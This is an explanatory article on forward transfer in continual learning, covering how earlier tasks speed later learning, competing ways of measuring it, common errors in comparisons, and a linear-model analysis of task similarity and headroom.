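# Forward transfer in continual learning: when a solution learned on one task helps with a later one

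## What forward transfer is

Forward transfer is the effect of earlier tasks on how fast, or how well, a neural network learns a later one. The term is used in continual learning, where one model trains on a sequence of tasks with little or no access to data from earlier tasks. The effect is positive when earlier training helps and negative when it hinders.

*Shortcut Solutions Learned by Transformers Impair Continual Compositional Reasoning* (Redman, Johnson and Robinson, 2026) shows positive forward transfer in a small experiment. Networks were trained to read short chains of instructions in shuffled order and work out every value. In one chain, *a* starts as "spin", *b* applies "val" to *a*, *c* applies "reflect" to *b*, and *d* applies "reflect" to *c*. "Val" leaves a value alone and "reflect" swaps "spin" with "mirror", so the right answers are spin, spin, mirror, spin. After 100 epochs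 (passes through the training data), the vocabulary changed so that the values were "rotate" and "reflect", and the word that swaps them was "mirror".

ALBERT, one of the two kinds of network in the study, learned the new chains in many fewer epochs than the first ones. Two of the old words had switched roles, "reflect" from instruction to value and "mirror" from value to instruction, so a memorized word list would have hurt more than it helped. ALBERT may have reused something it had learned about following a chain, though this is hard to confirm.

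### Learning tasks in sequence

A task here is a set of training examples with its own inputs and correct answers. In *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) also require that the inputs of different tasks follow different statistical distributions.

A network can end up much less accurate when it learns tasks in sequence than when it learns them together. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, built 20 tasks from handwritten digits, each with the digits rotated by a different fixed angle. A network reached an average accuracy of 0.83 when trained on all the tasks shuffled together, but only 0.53 when trained on them one after another. With five passes over each task instead of one, the shuffled score rose to 0.89 and the sequential score fell to 0.43, because the extra training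 on each new task did more damage to performance on the old ones.

Researchers call such a sharp loss catastrophic forgetting. This is the extreme case of negative backward transfer. Backward transfer is the effect of learning a later task on performance at earlier ones, and it can also be positive. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's own method, GEM, stores some examples from each task and corrects any weight update that would raise the error on them. After a single pass over the rotated digits with GEM, average accuracy on earlier tasks was 0.05 higher than it had been just after the network learned them.

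Measuring forward transfer requires a baseline, since a network may learn its second task quickly just because the task is easy. The usual baseline is the same model trained from scratch on the later task alone, starting from random or original weights and under the same budget. *Separating the what and how of compositional computation* (2025) defines forward transfer as positive when the test error on a task falls faster after training on another task than it does from scratch. According to *Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* (2026), what a model learns on a task is the sum of what it gets from the task's own data and what it gets from the past, and no standard metric measures the second part directly.

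Negative forward transfer is easy to produce. In *Progressive Neural Networks*, Rusu, Rabinowitz and colleagues (2016) took networks trained on one version of the video game Pong and retrained only their output layer on altered versions, such as one with a flipped screen. Averaged over training, these networks scored 35% as much as a network trained only on the altered game. Networks that were retrained in full scored 181% as much. The earlier training was the same in both cases, so whether transfer was positive or negative depended on how much of the network could change.

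Plasticity is a network's capacity to learn something new after it has already been trained. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) showed that standard methods gradually lose it over a long run of tasks, until a deep network learns no better than a shallow one. This loss makes forward transfer harder to interpret. *ARROW* (2026) argues that earlier learning shouldn't be expected to help when tasks are unrelated, so zero transfer means that plasticity is intact and a negative value signals a barrier to new learning. When tasks are related, the forward transfer score combines the benefit of earlier learning with the effect of any plasticity loss. *Merge then Realign* (2025), a study of language models that learn to handle one new kind of input after another, reports positive forward transfer in the early stages and a decline at the fourth,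 which it attributes to plasticity loss becoming dominant. A decline in forward transfer along a sequence may therefore mean that the network has become less able to learn, even if the earlier tasks are just as relevant.

Forward transfer is separate from forgetting. In the chain experiment, ALBERT learned each new vocabulary faster, but its accuracy on the previous one still dropped to nearly zero. Conversely, *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) notes that methods that reduce forgetting often impair the learning of new material, a trade-off known as the stability-plasticity dilemma.

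### Three neighbouring ideas

Ordinary transfer learning has one source and one target, and the network does not need to retain what it learned from the source. The standard method is to pre-train a network on a large body of data and then fine-tune it, which means training it further on the task of interest. A practitioner with ten tasks can fine-tune ten separate copies, and it does not matter what each copy forgets. Rusu and colleagues pointed out that when the tasks form a series, fine-tuning destroys the earlier function, and it is unclear which earlier model the next one should start from.

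In multi-task learning, a model trains on all the tasks together, as with the shuffled digits above. Knowledge can pass between tasks, but no task comes before another, so the transfer has no forward direction.

Generalization without further training is the phenomenon most easily confused with forward transfer. Redman and colleagues trained their networks on the first four values of a chain and also tested them on a fifth and sixth. ALBERT got these right, while BERT stayed around 50%, which is chance. ALBERT's success is length generalization, meaning correct performance on inputs longer than those used in training, and it involves no new learning. The term "forward transfer" adds to the confusion because it has more than one meaning. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's forward transfer metric measures a network's performance on a task *before* it has trained on that task, and *Rethinking Transfer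 in Continual Learning* explicitly distinguishes its usage from theirs. The two measures can disagree, since a network may score at chance on a new vocabulary before training on it and still learn it in a few epochs.

### Where the idea comes from

Research on transfer predates neural networks. In 1901 the psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise estimating the areas of rectangles, then tested them on other shapes. The improvement carried over only in part, and less to dissimilar shapes than to similar ones. They concluded that practice in one activity improves another only where the two share elements. Stevo Bozinovski and Ante Fulgosi gave a mathematical account of transfer in neural network training in 1976, and by 1981 an experiment on images of letters had shown both positive and negative transfer. Forward transfer along a whole sequence of tasks became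 a stated design goal in 2016 with Rusu and colleagues' progressive networks, which add a new network for each task, freeze the old ones, and let the new one use their features. A year later Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made forward transfer one of three metrics for judging a continual learner, but they largely set it aside to concentrate on forgetting. Their tasks were identified only by number, so they expected little forward transfer in their zero-shot sense.

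### Tokens, layers and attention patterns

ALBERT and BERT are both transformers, an architecture that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation. A transformer represents each token (a word, piece of a word or symbol) as a vector, or list of numbers, and revises it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention step, the only place where information moves between tokens, followed by a small feed-forward network that processes each token separately.

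The attention step runs in several heads side by side. For each token *i*, a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. It compares the query of token *i* with the key of every token *j* and turns the results into weights:

$$w_{ij} = \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here *d* is the length of the key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and makes them sum to 1 for each *i*. Token *i* then receives the sum of all the value vectors, each multiplied by its weight. Each head learns its own way of producing queries and keys, so different heads can pick up different relationships.

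An attention pattern is the table of these weights for one head and one input. Zhang, Backurs and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Transformers with LEGO*, the paper that introduced the chain task, describe a pattern they call association, in which each token attends to every occurrence of the same token. For the input "a = 1; b = −a", leaving out the punctuation, an ideal association head would have this pattern:

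| Token receiving ↓ / token read → | a (first) | 1 | b | − | a (second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **a (first)** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| **1** | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **b** | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **−** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| **a (second)** | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |

Each row shows where one token gets its information. The last row matters most because the second *a* takes half of its input from the first *a*, however far apart they are. Zhang and colleagues call the complementary pattern manipulation, a local pattern that carries a value from the right-hand side of an instruction to the left-hand side. Together the two patterns can solve the example. A manipulation head passes 1 to the first *a*, an association head copies it to the second *a*, and another round of manipulation brings it to *b* with the sign flipped. A longer chain needs more rounds of these steps.

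A pattern like this shows where information could have come from, but not what the value vectors contained, what the feed-forward network did with them, or whether the final answer depended on that head.

### BERT and ALBERT

In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) presented a transformer for language in which every token can attend to tokens on both its left and its right. Each layer has its own weights, and the base version has 12 layers with 12 heads each, giving 144 attention patterns for any one input. To save memory, Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *ALBERT*, used the same weights in every layer, which is called weight sharing. By their count, the base version of BERT has 108 million parameters and the base version of ALBERT has 12 million, although part of the saving comes from storing the vocabulary more compactly.

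Weight sharing also changes which procedures the network learns easily. Each layer of BERT can do a different job, but ALBERT has to do the same thing at every layer, like a loop in a computer program. Zhang and colleagues argued that this suits chains of instructions. If the shared layer learns to resolve one link, running it twelve times resolves several, including in chains longer than those seen in training. BERT could represent the same loop, but it would have to learn the step separately in each layer. In the chain experiments, "BERT" and "ALBERT" refer only to the architectures, because Redman and colleagues started both networks from random weights, without language training.

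### General and shortcut solutions

Two networks can give the same answers on their training task but compute them differently. In the chain "a = 1; b = −a; c = b; d = −c", working link by link gives 1, −1, −1, 1. A quicker way to find *d* is to count the minus signs in the whole input. There are two, an even number, so *d* is 1. Zhang and colleagues trained BERT and ALBERT from random weights on every variable in the chain. Both networks learned the last variable before almost all the others, and the researchers suggest that they were counting minus signs.

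The link-by-link method is a general solution, a procedure that also works on longer inputs or on new tasks with the same structure. Counting is a shortcut solution, a rule that fits the training cases but fails outside them. Counting gives the right value for *d* but the wrong value for *c*, because a count over the whole input includes the minus sign after *c*.

The difference matters for reuse because a later task may keep the chain but drop the regularity behind the shortcut. Suppose the next task has three possible values, and each instruction either leaves the value alone or moves it to the next one. A network that follows the chain link by link has to relearn what a single instruction does, but it can keep the rest of its procedure. Whether a count is odd or even no longer determines the answer. But a shortcut can also carry over. When the vocabulary changes from "spin" and "mirror"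 to "rotate" and "reflect", counting the swaps works just as well once the network has learned which word to count. Several of the BERT networks that Redman and colleagues trained did show forward transfer, although BERT networks in general failed on longer chains. By itself, then, fast learning of a second task is weak evidence that a network found a general procedure on the first.

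## How forward transfer is measured

Forward transfer has no single agreed measure. Researchers may compare networks before they train on the new task, after they train on it, or by how quickly they learn in between, and these comparisons can disagree about the same network. An invented example shows how. Suppose a task has two possible answers, so that guessing gives an accuracy of .50. One network learns the task from scratch, and an identical one learns it after an earlier task. Their test accuracies are:

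| Epoch | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From scratch** | .50 | .60 | .75 | .91 | .95 |
| **After an earlier task** | .50 | .85 | .92 | .95 | .95 |

The earlier task clearly helped, since the second network is 25 percentage points ahead after 10 epochs. But the two networks are equally accurate at the start and end of training.

### Accuracy before training

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato test a network on every task each time it finishes one. Let $R_{i,j}$ be its accuracy on task *j* after training on task *i*, and let $\bar b_j$ be the accuracy of a randomly initialized network on task *j*. For *T* tasks, their forward transfer score is

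$$\text{FWT} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{i=2}^{T}\left(R_{i-1,i} - \bar b_i\right)$$

Each term is the network's accuracy on a task just before it starts training on that task, minus the accuracy of an untrained network. This is a zero-shot score, because the network has not yet trained on any examples of the task. In the invented example, the term is .50 − .50 = 0.

The score doesn't measure how well a network learns the new task. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggest that a network could score well if given a written description of the task. The score can also be negative when the network would go on to learn the task very well. For example, a network that has learned to answer "spin" or "mirror" may keep giving those answers when the right ones are "rotate" and "reflect", and so do worse at first than a random network.

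Researchers still use this formula, but some change the baseline, and with it the meaning of the number. *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) subtracts the performance of "an untrained or reference model", two baselines that could be far apart. *FreeMOCA* (2026), a study of malicious code analysis, subtracts nothing and averages the accuracy on every task not yet learned:

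$$\text{FWT} = \frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i<j}R_{i,j}$$

A network that guessed on two-choice tasks would score .50 by this formula and 0 by the original. For language models, *Efficient Continual Learning in Language Models via Thalamically Routed Cortical Columns* (2026) replaces accuracy with the logarithm of perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. The score is an earlier baseline value minus the value just before training on a task, so a positive score still means improvement.

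In *A Domain-Agnostic Approach for Characterization of Lifelong Learning Systems*, Baker, New and colleagues (2023) divide performance on a second task after learning the first task by performance on the second task before learning the first. A ratio of 1 means no transfer. They chose this "jumpstart" measure partly because analysing whole learning curves can require a lot of computation.

One of their own case studies shows the drawback of that choice. META-KFO, a system for classifying household objects, scored exactly 1.00 on forward transfer but 3.40 on sample efficiency, which compares a system's performance and learning speed with those of a network trained on one task alone (1 means equal). The developers designed META-KFO to adapt quickly, but it starts adapting only when it sees data from the new task, so a test before that point could not detect the adaptation.

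### Accuracy just after training

Another approach is to let the network finish the new task and compare it with the from-scratch baseline. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026), a study of robot manipulation, uses

$$\text{FWT}_k = \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j=2}^{k}\left(c_{j,j}-\bar c_j\right)$$

where $c_{j,j}$ is the score on task *j* right after training on it and $\bar c_j$ is the score of a model trained on that task alone. In the example this gives .95 − .95 = 0, because both networks have reached the same ceiling.

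Measured forward transfer depends on when training stops. It would be +.25 at epoch 10 and +.17 at epoch 20. This dependence is reasonable if the training budget is a real constraint, for example if a robot gets only a fixed number of demonstrations. But if the researcher simply chose a generous number of epochs, the gain may vanish only because training ran that long. *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) notes a related problem with its own end-of-training measure, which misses any collapse in performance that recovers by the end of training.

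### The area between learning curves

Wołczyk, Pascanu and colleagues (2021), in *Continual World*, introduced a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm learns a series of tasks, such as using a hammer or closing a window. They compare the whole learning curve with the curve from scratch. If AUC is the average success rate over the training period, the score for one task is

$$\text{FT} = \frac{\text{AUC}-\text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}{1-\text{AUC}_{\text{scratch}}}$$

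The numerator is the average gap between the two curves, and the denominator is the average distance from the scratch curve to perfect performance. A score of 1 means perfect performance from the first step, 0 means no difference on average, and a negative score means that the earlier tasks lowered average performance. *A Survey of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2025) treats this as the standard definition on common benchmarks for agents that learn from rewards, and warns against confusing it with other transfer scores.

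In the invented example, joining the points with straight lines gives an average accuracy of .746 from scratch and .861 after the earlier task. The score is

$$\frac{.861-.746}{1-.746}\approx .45$$

The earlier task therefore closed about 45% of the gap between the scratch curve and perfect performance.

The score combines learning speed with final accuracy, so faster learning and higher final accuracy can produce the same score. It also depends on the length of training. If both networks stayed at .95 until epoch 100, the score would fall to .35, even though the early advantage was the same. A score of 1 is impossible on a task where accuracy cannot exceed .95. Even a network that had .95 accuracy from the start would score only .80 over the original 40 epochs.

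Easy tasks can dominate the average across tasks because their scores have a small denominator. When the scratch average is .90, raising the average success rate by .02 adds .20 to the score, but when the scratch average is .20, the same gain adds only .025. Easy tasks can also produce very negative scores, down to −9 when the scratch average is .90. Wołczyk and colleagues excluded trivial tasks with a scratch average of 1, for which the formula would divide by zero. They also acknowledge that the score depends on the learning algorithm's settings.

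### Epochs to a threshold

Redman and colleagues measure how long a network takes to become accurate. Their continual version of the chain task is called continual LEGO, after the original task's name, Learning Equality and Group Operations. Let $n_i$ be the number of epochs, counted from the start of task *i*, until accuracy on the fourth value in the chain first exceeds 90%. Their forward transfer score, as they describe it in words, is

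$$\text{FT} = \frac{n_1}{n_2}$$

A score of 2 means that the second task took half as many epochs as the first. The invented example includes a proper from-scratch run, so that run's epoch count is the numerator. Accuracy first exceeds 90% at epoch 30 from scratch and at epoch 20 after the earlier task, so the score is 30/20 = 1.5.

The ratio is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the threshold. The same two curves give a ratio of 2 at a threshold of 70%, 3 at 80% and 1.33 at 94%. The ratio is undefined if a network never reaches the threshold, which is a practical problem here because one of the four full-size BERT networks never learned the fourth value in the later vocabularies. Averaging ratios across runs can also mislead. If one run learns twice as fast and another half as fast, the ratios are 2 and 0.5, and their average of 1.25 suggests a benefit, a problem that averaging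 the logarithms of the ratios avoids.

The formula printed in the paper's appendix does not match its description. Training on task *i* should cover epochs 100(*i* − 1) + 1 to 100*i*, but the formula uses epochs 100*i* + 1 to 100(*i* + 1). For the first task, those are the epochs in which the network trains on the second. The formula also counts epochs from the start of the whole run, when it should count them from the start of the task. As printed, the numerator is at most 200 and the denominator is at least 201, so the score could never exceed 1. Yet the paper interprets scores far above 1 as strong transfer and reports forward transfer for many networks.

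Two other formulas in the appendix contain errors. The one for task accuracy sums accuracy over 100 epochs and divides by 10, but the text describes an average over the last 10 epochs. The note on the forgetting measure defines 0 as perfect maintenance, but then defines −1 as no catastrophic forgetting. These look like mistakes in the write-up. The verbal definitions fit the reported results, so anyone repeating the experiment should use those.

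### A probe on the frozen network

All the measures that depend on training can give a low score even when the network has learned something useful from earlier tasks. Because of the stability-plasticity dilemma, the restrictions a method places on the network to protect old tasks may also slow its learning on the new one.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Is Forgetting Less a Good Inductive Bias for Forward Transfer?*, propose separating the two. When a new task arrives, they freeze the part of the network that turns an image into a list of features. They take *k* examples of each class from the new task, train a temporary linear classifier on the frozen features, and measure its accuracy on the task's test set. They then discard the classifier and continue the normal training. With $\text{Fwt}_j^k$ as the accuracy on task *j* + 1 using the features learned up to task *j*, the overall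 score for *N* tasks is

$$\text{AvgFwt}^k = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j=1}^{N-1}\text{Fwt}_j^k$$

Chen and colleagues used values of *k* from 5 to 100 on most of their benchmarks. They used the score to ask whether networks that forget less also transfer better. They criticize earlier work, including Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's, for measuring transfer after the network has begun training on the new task, although the GEM formula uses accuracy from before that training.

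The probe score is an accuracy with no baseline subtracted. Researchers can use it to rank two methods on the same tasks, but to show that the earlier tasks helped, they also need to probe a network that never learned them.

A linear probe also detects only what a simple classifier can extract from the network's fixed features. For example, a network that has learned to follow a chain of instructions might be given one containing a new word, "rotate". The vector for that word is still random, so a probe may find nothing useful. If the network's weights can be updated, however, it may need to learn only the new word.

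The two kinds of test can give very different results. In *Disentangling Transfer in Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Wołczyk, Zając and colleagues studied all 100 ordered pairs of ten robot tasks from *Continual World*. They carried over the critic, the part of the system that estimates how much reward an action will bring. When all of the critic's weights could keep changing, the average area score was +.20. When only its output layer could change, the average was −1.29, and all 100 pairs had negative scores. The same weights were a good starting point for training on the new task but nearly useless as frozen features. The researchers think the cause may be specific to learning from rewards, where errors in the critic also disturb the training of the part that chooses actions.

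Chen and colleagues note that the temporary test could instead retrain a copy of the whole network. This still removes the restrictions imposed by the continual learning method, and it measures the benefit of a good starting point as well as that of good features. This version seems better for testing whether a network can reuse a procedure.

### Gain in training examples

A gain of .05 in accuracy may be trivial on one task and very hard to get on another. One way to give it a practical meaning is to ask how much extra data from the new task would have produced the same improvement. Let $S(N)$ be the accuracy after training on *N* examples from the task alone, and let *G* be the gain from earlier tasks at that budget. The method is to find the number $N'$ for which

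$$S(N') = S(N) + G$$

Earlier learning is then worth $N' - N$ extra examples.

*Rethinking Transfer in Continual Learning* applies this to a language model learning a numerical reasoning task. When the model trained on that task alone, accuracy rose from .397 with 10 examples to .588 with 500. Mixing in well-chosen data from earlier tasks raised the 10-example accuracy by .066, about as much as doubling the examples to 20 would have.

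To apply the same idea to the invented curves, suppose that every epoch used 100 fresh examples. After 1,000 examples, the network with earlier training reaches .85 accuracy. The scratch network would need about 2,600 to match it, so the earlier task saves roughly 1,600 examples. By 4,000 examples, the earlier task no longer helps. Any such figure needs to be reported with the number of training examples at which it was measured, because the benefit depends on headroom, the improvement that more data from the later task would still bring.

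This measure takes a lot of compute because it requires training from scratch at several data sizes. It is also unreliable where the curve of accuracy against data size is nearly flat, because a tiny gain in accuracy can then equal hundreds of examples. If the gain takes accuracy above the highest point on the curve, no number of examples on the curve matches it.

### Why the verdicts differ

The four measures that can be calculated directly from the invented curves give these results:

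| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot gain | .50 − .50 | 0 |
| Gain after training | .95 − .95 | 0 |
| Epochs to 90% | 30 / 20 | 1.5 |
| Area score | .115 / .254 | about .45 |

The first two measures each compare the curves at a single moment, and the curves happen to meet at both moments. The threshold ratio compares when the curves pass a given accuracy. The area score averages the gap between them over all of training, so it includes the large lead at epoch 10.

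Other curves would reverse the pattern. If the earlier task gave the network a higher initial accuracy but made it hard to train further, its accuracies might be .70, .75, .78, .80 and .80. The zero-shot gain would then be +.20 and the gain after training −.15. The area score would be about +.09, since the early lead slightly outweighs the later deficit, and the threshold ratio would be undefined. Whether this counts as positive forward transfer depends on whether someone needs the network to work immediately or to become as accurate as possible.

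A learning curve is more informative than a zero-shot score about whether a network has learned something reusable. It is best to publish the whole curve, because readers can calculate several of these measures from it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato suggested a version of this in 2017, noting that with frequent testing, each column of their accuracy table becomes a learning curve.

### Errors in the comparison

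Even a well-chosen measure can give misleading results if the run with earlier training and the run from scratch differ in any other way. The most basic error is to leave out the from-scratch run and compare results on the second task with results on the first, because the first task may be harder.

Redman and colleagues did not train a separate network from scratch on the second vocabulary. They argue that the vocabularies are effectively the same task, so training from scratch on the first can substitute for training from scratch on the second. This is a good argument for those two, because both have two values and two instructions, related in the same way, and "rotate" should be no harder than "spin" for a network with random weights to learn. The third vocabulary is less clearly equivalent, because it uses "val" and "flip" both as values and as instructions, but the forward transfer score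 doesn't include it.

A weak baseline can make forward transfer look stronger than it is. *A continually expandable foundation model for brain MRI* (2026) compares continually trained networks that reconstruct brain scans against reference networks trained from scratch on a reduced budget. The references did so badly on point-by-point error that the paper cautions against reading the gains over them as strong transfer. On structural similarity, where the references were competitive, the continually trained networks were slightly worse, by .013 to .072.

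The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also has to follow the same course in both runs. Redman and colleagues lowered theirs along a cosine curve with a setting called $T_{\max}$ of 200, but trained for 100 epochs on each of three vocabularies. The setting comes from the original experiment by Zhang and colleagues, where it matched a single run of 200 epochs. $T_{\max}$ is also the name used in PyTorch's *CosineAnnealingLR*, a scheduler in a widely used programming library, which presumably supplied the curve. With a minimum rate of zero, the rate at epoch *t* is

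$$\eta_t = \frac{\eta_{\max}}{2}\left(1+\cos\frac{\pi t}{T_{\max}}\right)$$

According to the PyTorch documentation, this scheduler does not restart by itself, and Redman and colleagues do not state whether they restarted it for each vocabulary. If they did, the learning rate fell from its maximum to half the maximum each time, and the comparison is fair. Otherwise, the rate fell to half the maximum during the first vocabulary and to zero during the second, then climbed back to half during the third. It would have averaged 82% of the maximum for the first vocabulary and only 18% for the second.

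A lower learning rate would usually slow learning, so if the schedule did not restart, the score would probably understate ALBERT's transfer. The lower rate might also explain part of BERT's difficulty with later vocabularies. Redman and colleagues report that ALBERT learned faster with each new vocabulary. This is some indirect evidence for a restart, since the speedup would be surprising if the learning rate had been near zero at the start of the third vocabulary. A from-scratch run on the second vocabulary, with the schedule used there, would show whether the score understates ALBERT's transfer.

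Task order is another source of error, because some tasks, such as pulling out a peg in *Continual World*, benefit from almost any earlier training. Placing these tasks late in the sequence raises the average, whatever the method. Wołczyk and colleagues repeated their tests with a different order, and their conclusions held. The continual LEGO study used only one order. Reversing its first two vocabularies would have been a useful check and provided the missing from-scratch run.

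Yin, Li and Xiong (2022), in *ConTinTin*, built variation in order into the measure itself. They gave a language model a series of tasks described by written instructions. For each target task *t*, they drew a random chain of other tasks and taught the model the target after *k* − 1 of them, then separately after *k* + *i* − 1 of them. The score is the average of

$$M_{k+i}(t) - M_k(t)$$

over many chains and all the targets, where *M* is the performance on the target in each case. Because the target is the same on both sides, its difficulty cancels out. The result is the benefit of *i* additional earlier tasks, which is not quite the same as the benefit of having any earlier tasks at all.

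Finally, runs that differ only in their random starting point, or seed, can give very different results. Zhang and colleagues saw accuracy vary considerably between runs of the original chain task, though ALBERT generalized better than BERT trained from random weights in every run. Redman and colleagues used four seeds for each network, so the one BERT network that failed was a quarter of the sample. *Continual World* typically used 20 seeds.

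Results can be quite uncertain even with ten seeds. The study of the 100 robot task pairs also carried over the actor, the part of the system that chooses actions. The average area score was .06, with a 90% confidence interval from .03 to .10, so there was probably a small benefit overall. But for 65 of the pairs the interval included zero, so it was unclear whether the earlier task had helped or hindered.

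## How similar the tasks must be, and how much must be left to learn

Earlier training changes the weights a network starts with on a new task. Whether this helps depends on how close those weights are to the new task's solution, and on how much of that solution the task's data leaves undetermined. For a linear model, a few lines of algebra show how these two factors combine.

### The simplest case

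Suppose each input *x* is a list of *d* independent standard normal numbers, and the correct answer is the weighted sum $x \cdot w^*$, without noise. The model is a list of weights *w* that starts at $w_0$, and gradient descent reduces its squared error on *n* training examples, where *n* is smaller than *d*. With fewer examples than weights, infinitely many choices of *w* fit the data perfectly, and the starting point determines which one training reaches.

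The gradient for each example is a multiple of that example's input. Training can therefore move the weights only along the *n* directions that the inputs span, and everything outside those directions stays as it was in $w_0$. Training ends when the model fits every example, which means that it matches $w^*$ in all *n* directions. If *P* is the projection onto those directions, then

$$w = w_0 + P(w^*-w_0), \qquad w^*-w=(I-P)(w^*-w_0)$$

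On a new input, the expected squared error equals the squared distance between *w* and $w^*$, because the input numbers are independent and have variance 1. The *n* directions are random and none is special, so on average *P* captures a fraction *n/d* of the squared length of any fixed vector. The expected error is what remains:

$$\mathbb{E}\|w-w^*\|^2=\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\|w^*-w_0\|^2$$

*Theory on Forgetting and Generalization of Continual Learning* (Lin, Ju and colleagues, 2023) uses the same projection argument to prove a more general version, with noise and any number of tasks.

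Now take two tasks whose true weight vectors both have length 1, and let *c* be the cosine of the angle between them. A model trained from scratch starts at zero, at a squared distance of 1 from the second solution. A model that has learned the first task perfectly starts at a squared distance of 2 − 2*c*. The reduction in error from having learned the first task is therefore

$$\text{gain}=\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\bigl(1-(2-2c)\bigr)=\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)(2c-1)$$

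With *d* = 100, this gives:

| Examples of task 2 | Cosine | Error from scratch | Error after task 1 | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | .8 | .80 | .32 | +.48 |
| 20 | .3 | .80 | 1.12 | −.32 |
| 90 | .8 | .10 | .04 | +.06 |
| 90 | .3 | .10 | .14 | −.04 |

The factor 2*c* − 1 measures similarity. It is positive only if the cosine *c* exceeds 1/2, which means the angle between the tasks is less than 60 degrees. Tasks with a cosine of .3 point in broadly the same direction but still fall below this threshold. Starting from the weights of an unrelated task, with a cosine of zero, does even more harm, because those weights are wrong for the new task and 20 examples correct only a fifth of the error.

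The factor 1 − *n/d* is the headroom, meaning the error that a model trained from scratch still has and that enough further examples would remove. Once *n* reaches *d*, the data determine every weight, so both models reach the same solution and the earlier task makes no difference.

The amount left to learn affects the absolute size of the gain. It changes neither whether the earlier task helps or hurts nor the proportion of the error removed. At a cosine of .8, the earlier task removes 60% of the error whether there are 20 examples or 90. But this is equivalent to having 48 extra examples when there are 20, and only 6 extra when there are 90.

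### What moves the threshold

The threshold of 1/2 applies only when the two weight vectors are equally long. In general, starting from the first solution helps if that solution is closer to the second one than zero is, which requires

$$c>\frac{\|w_1^*\|}{2\|w_2^*\|}$$

A long first vector raises the threshold, which suggests shrinking the old weights before starting on the new task. If the model starts from $a\,w_1^*$ and both vectors have length 1, the gain is $(1-n/d)(2ac-a^2)$. The gain is largest when *a* = *c*, where it equals $(1-n/d)c^2$ and is never negative. For 20 examples and a cosine of .3, multiplying the old weights by .3 turns the loss of .32 into a gain of about .07. So the first task's solution was useful, and the harm came from starting too far along its direction.

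*Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for ridge regression, a linear method that penalizes large weights. To help the second task when the two are imperfectly aligned in the usual way, the penalty on the first task should be stronger than the one that works best for that task alone. The paper reports that the findings also hold qualitatively for networks trained on images and newsgroup posts.

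So far the model has learned the first task perfectly. If it had only *m* examples of that task, with noise of variance $\sigma^2$ in the answers, the result from Lin and colleagues leads to

$$\text{gain}=\left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)\left[\frac{m}{d}(2c-1)-\frac{m\sigma^2}{d-m-1}\right]$$

Without noise, the threshold stays at a cosine of 1/2, but the gain shrinks in proportion to *m*. With 20 examples of each task and a cosine of .8, the gain falls from .48 to about .10. Noise raises the threshold, to about .60 when *d* = 100, *m* = 50 and the noise variance is .1.

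With *m* = 90 and the same noise, learning the first task hurts performance on the second, even if the two are identical. The model has barely enough weights to fit 90 noisy answers exactly, and the weights take on extreme values to do so. *Transfer Learning of Linear Regression with Multiple Pretrained Models* (2026) describes the same effect, in which error on the new task peaks when an earlier task had about as many examples as the model has weights.

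Noise in the *second* task adds the same error to both runs, so it cancels out when the two are compared. Whether to transfer therefore doesn't depend on the amount of new data or its noise. *Source-Optimal Training is Transfer-Suboptimal* finds the same result when all input directions have equal variance.

In a longer sequence, the influence of each old task is multiplied by 1 − *n/d* with every task that follows. With 20 examples per task and *d* = 100, the previous task's dissimilarity has a weight of .16 in the error on the current task, and the dissimilarity of a task ten places back has a weight of about .02. Lin and colleagues' printed formula for forward transfer is the error after earlier tasks minus the error when learning from scratch, so a benefit comes out negative, although their text describes it as positive.

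The assumption of normally distributed inputs may matter little, because Ghane, Akhtiamov and Hassibi (2024) proved in *Universality in Transfer Learning for Linear Models* that the errors of large linear models before and after fine-tuning depend only on the means and covariances of the new task's data. The assumption that inputs vary equally in all directions is more restrictive, because real data rarely satisfy it.

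### From linear models to networks

The threshold of 1/2 also holds for networks with more layers, at least while the network stays linear. *Features are fate* (2024) analyses deep linear networks, which have several layers but no nonlinear steps between them, so the whole network still computes a weighted sum. When fine-tuning updates all the layers, transfer is positive for a cosine above 1/2 and negative below it.

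In networks that learn features, more data on the new task can make transfer harmful, not just less helpful, according to the theory in *Transfer Learning in Infinite Width Feature Learning Networks* (2025). As in the linear formula, transfer helps most when the new task has little data and is similar to the old one. But the features from the old task may also contain noise that overlaps with the new task. Once the new task has enough data, the harm from this noise can outweigh the benefit, and starting from scratch would work better. The paper finds that most of its conclusions also hold for small nonlinear networks, including one that learned to separate two classes of photographs and then a second pair that shared one of those classes.

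In *Continual Learning in the Teacher-Student Setup*, Lee, Goldt and Saxe (2021) found a more lasting kind of harm. A "student" network learned two tasks in sequence, each from a fixed "teacher" network that supplied the correct answers. Each teacher had one hidden unit with an S-shaped response. The student had two hidden units, enough to represent both teachers, and received a new output layer when the task changed. They measured task similarity by the cosine between the teachers' input weights.

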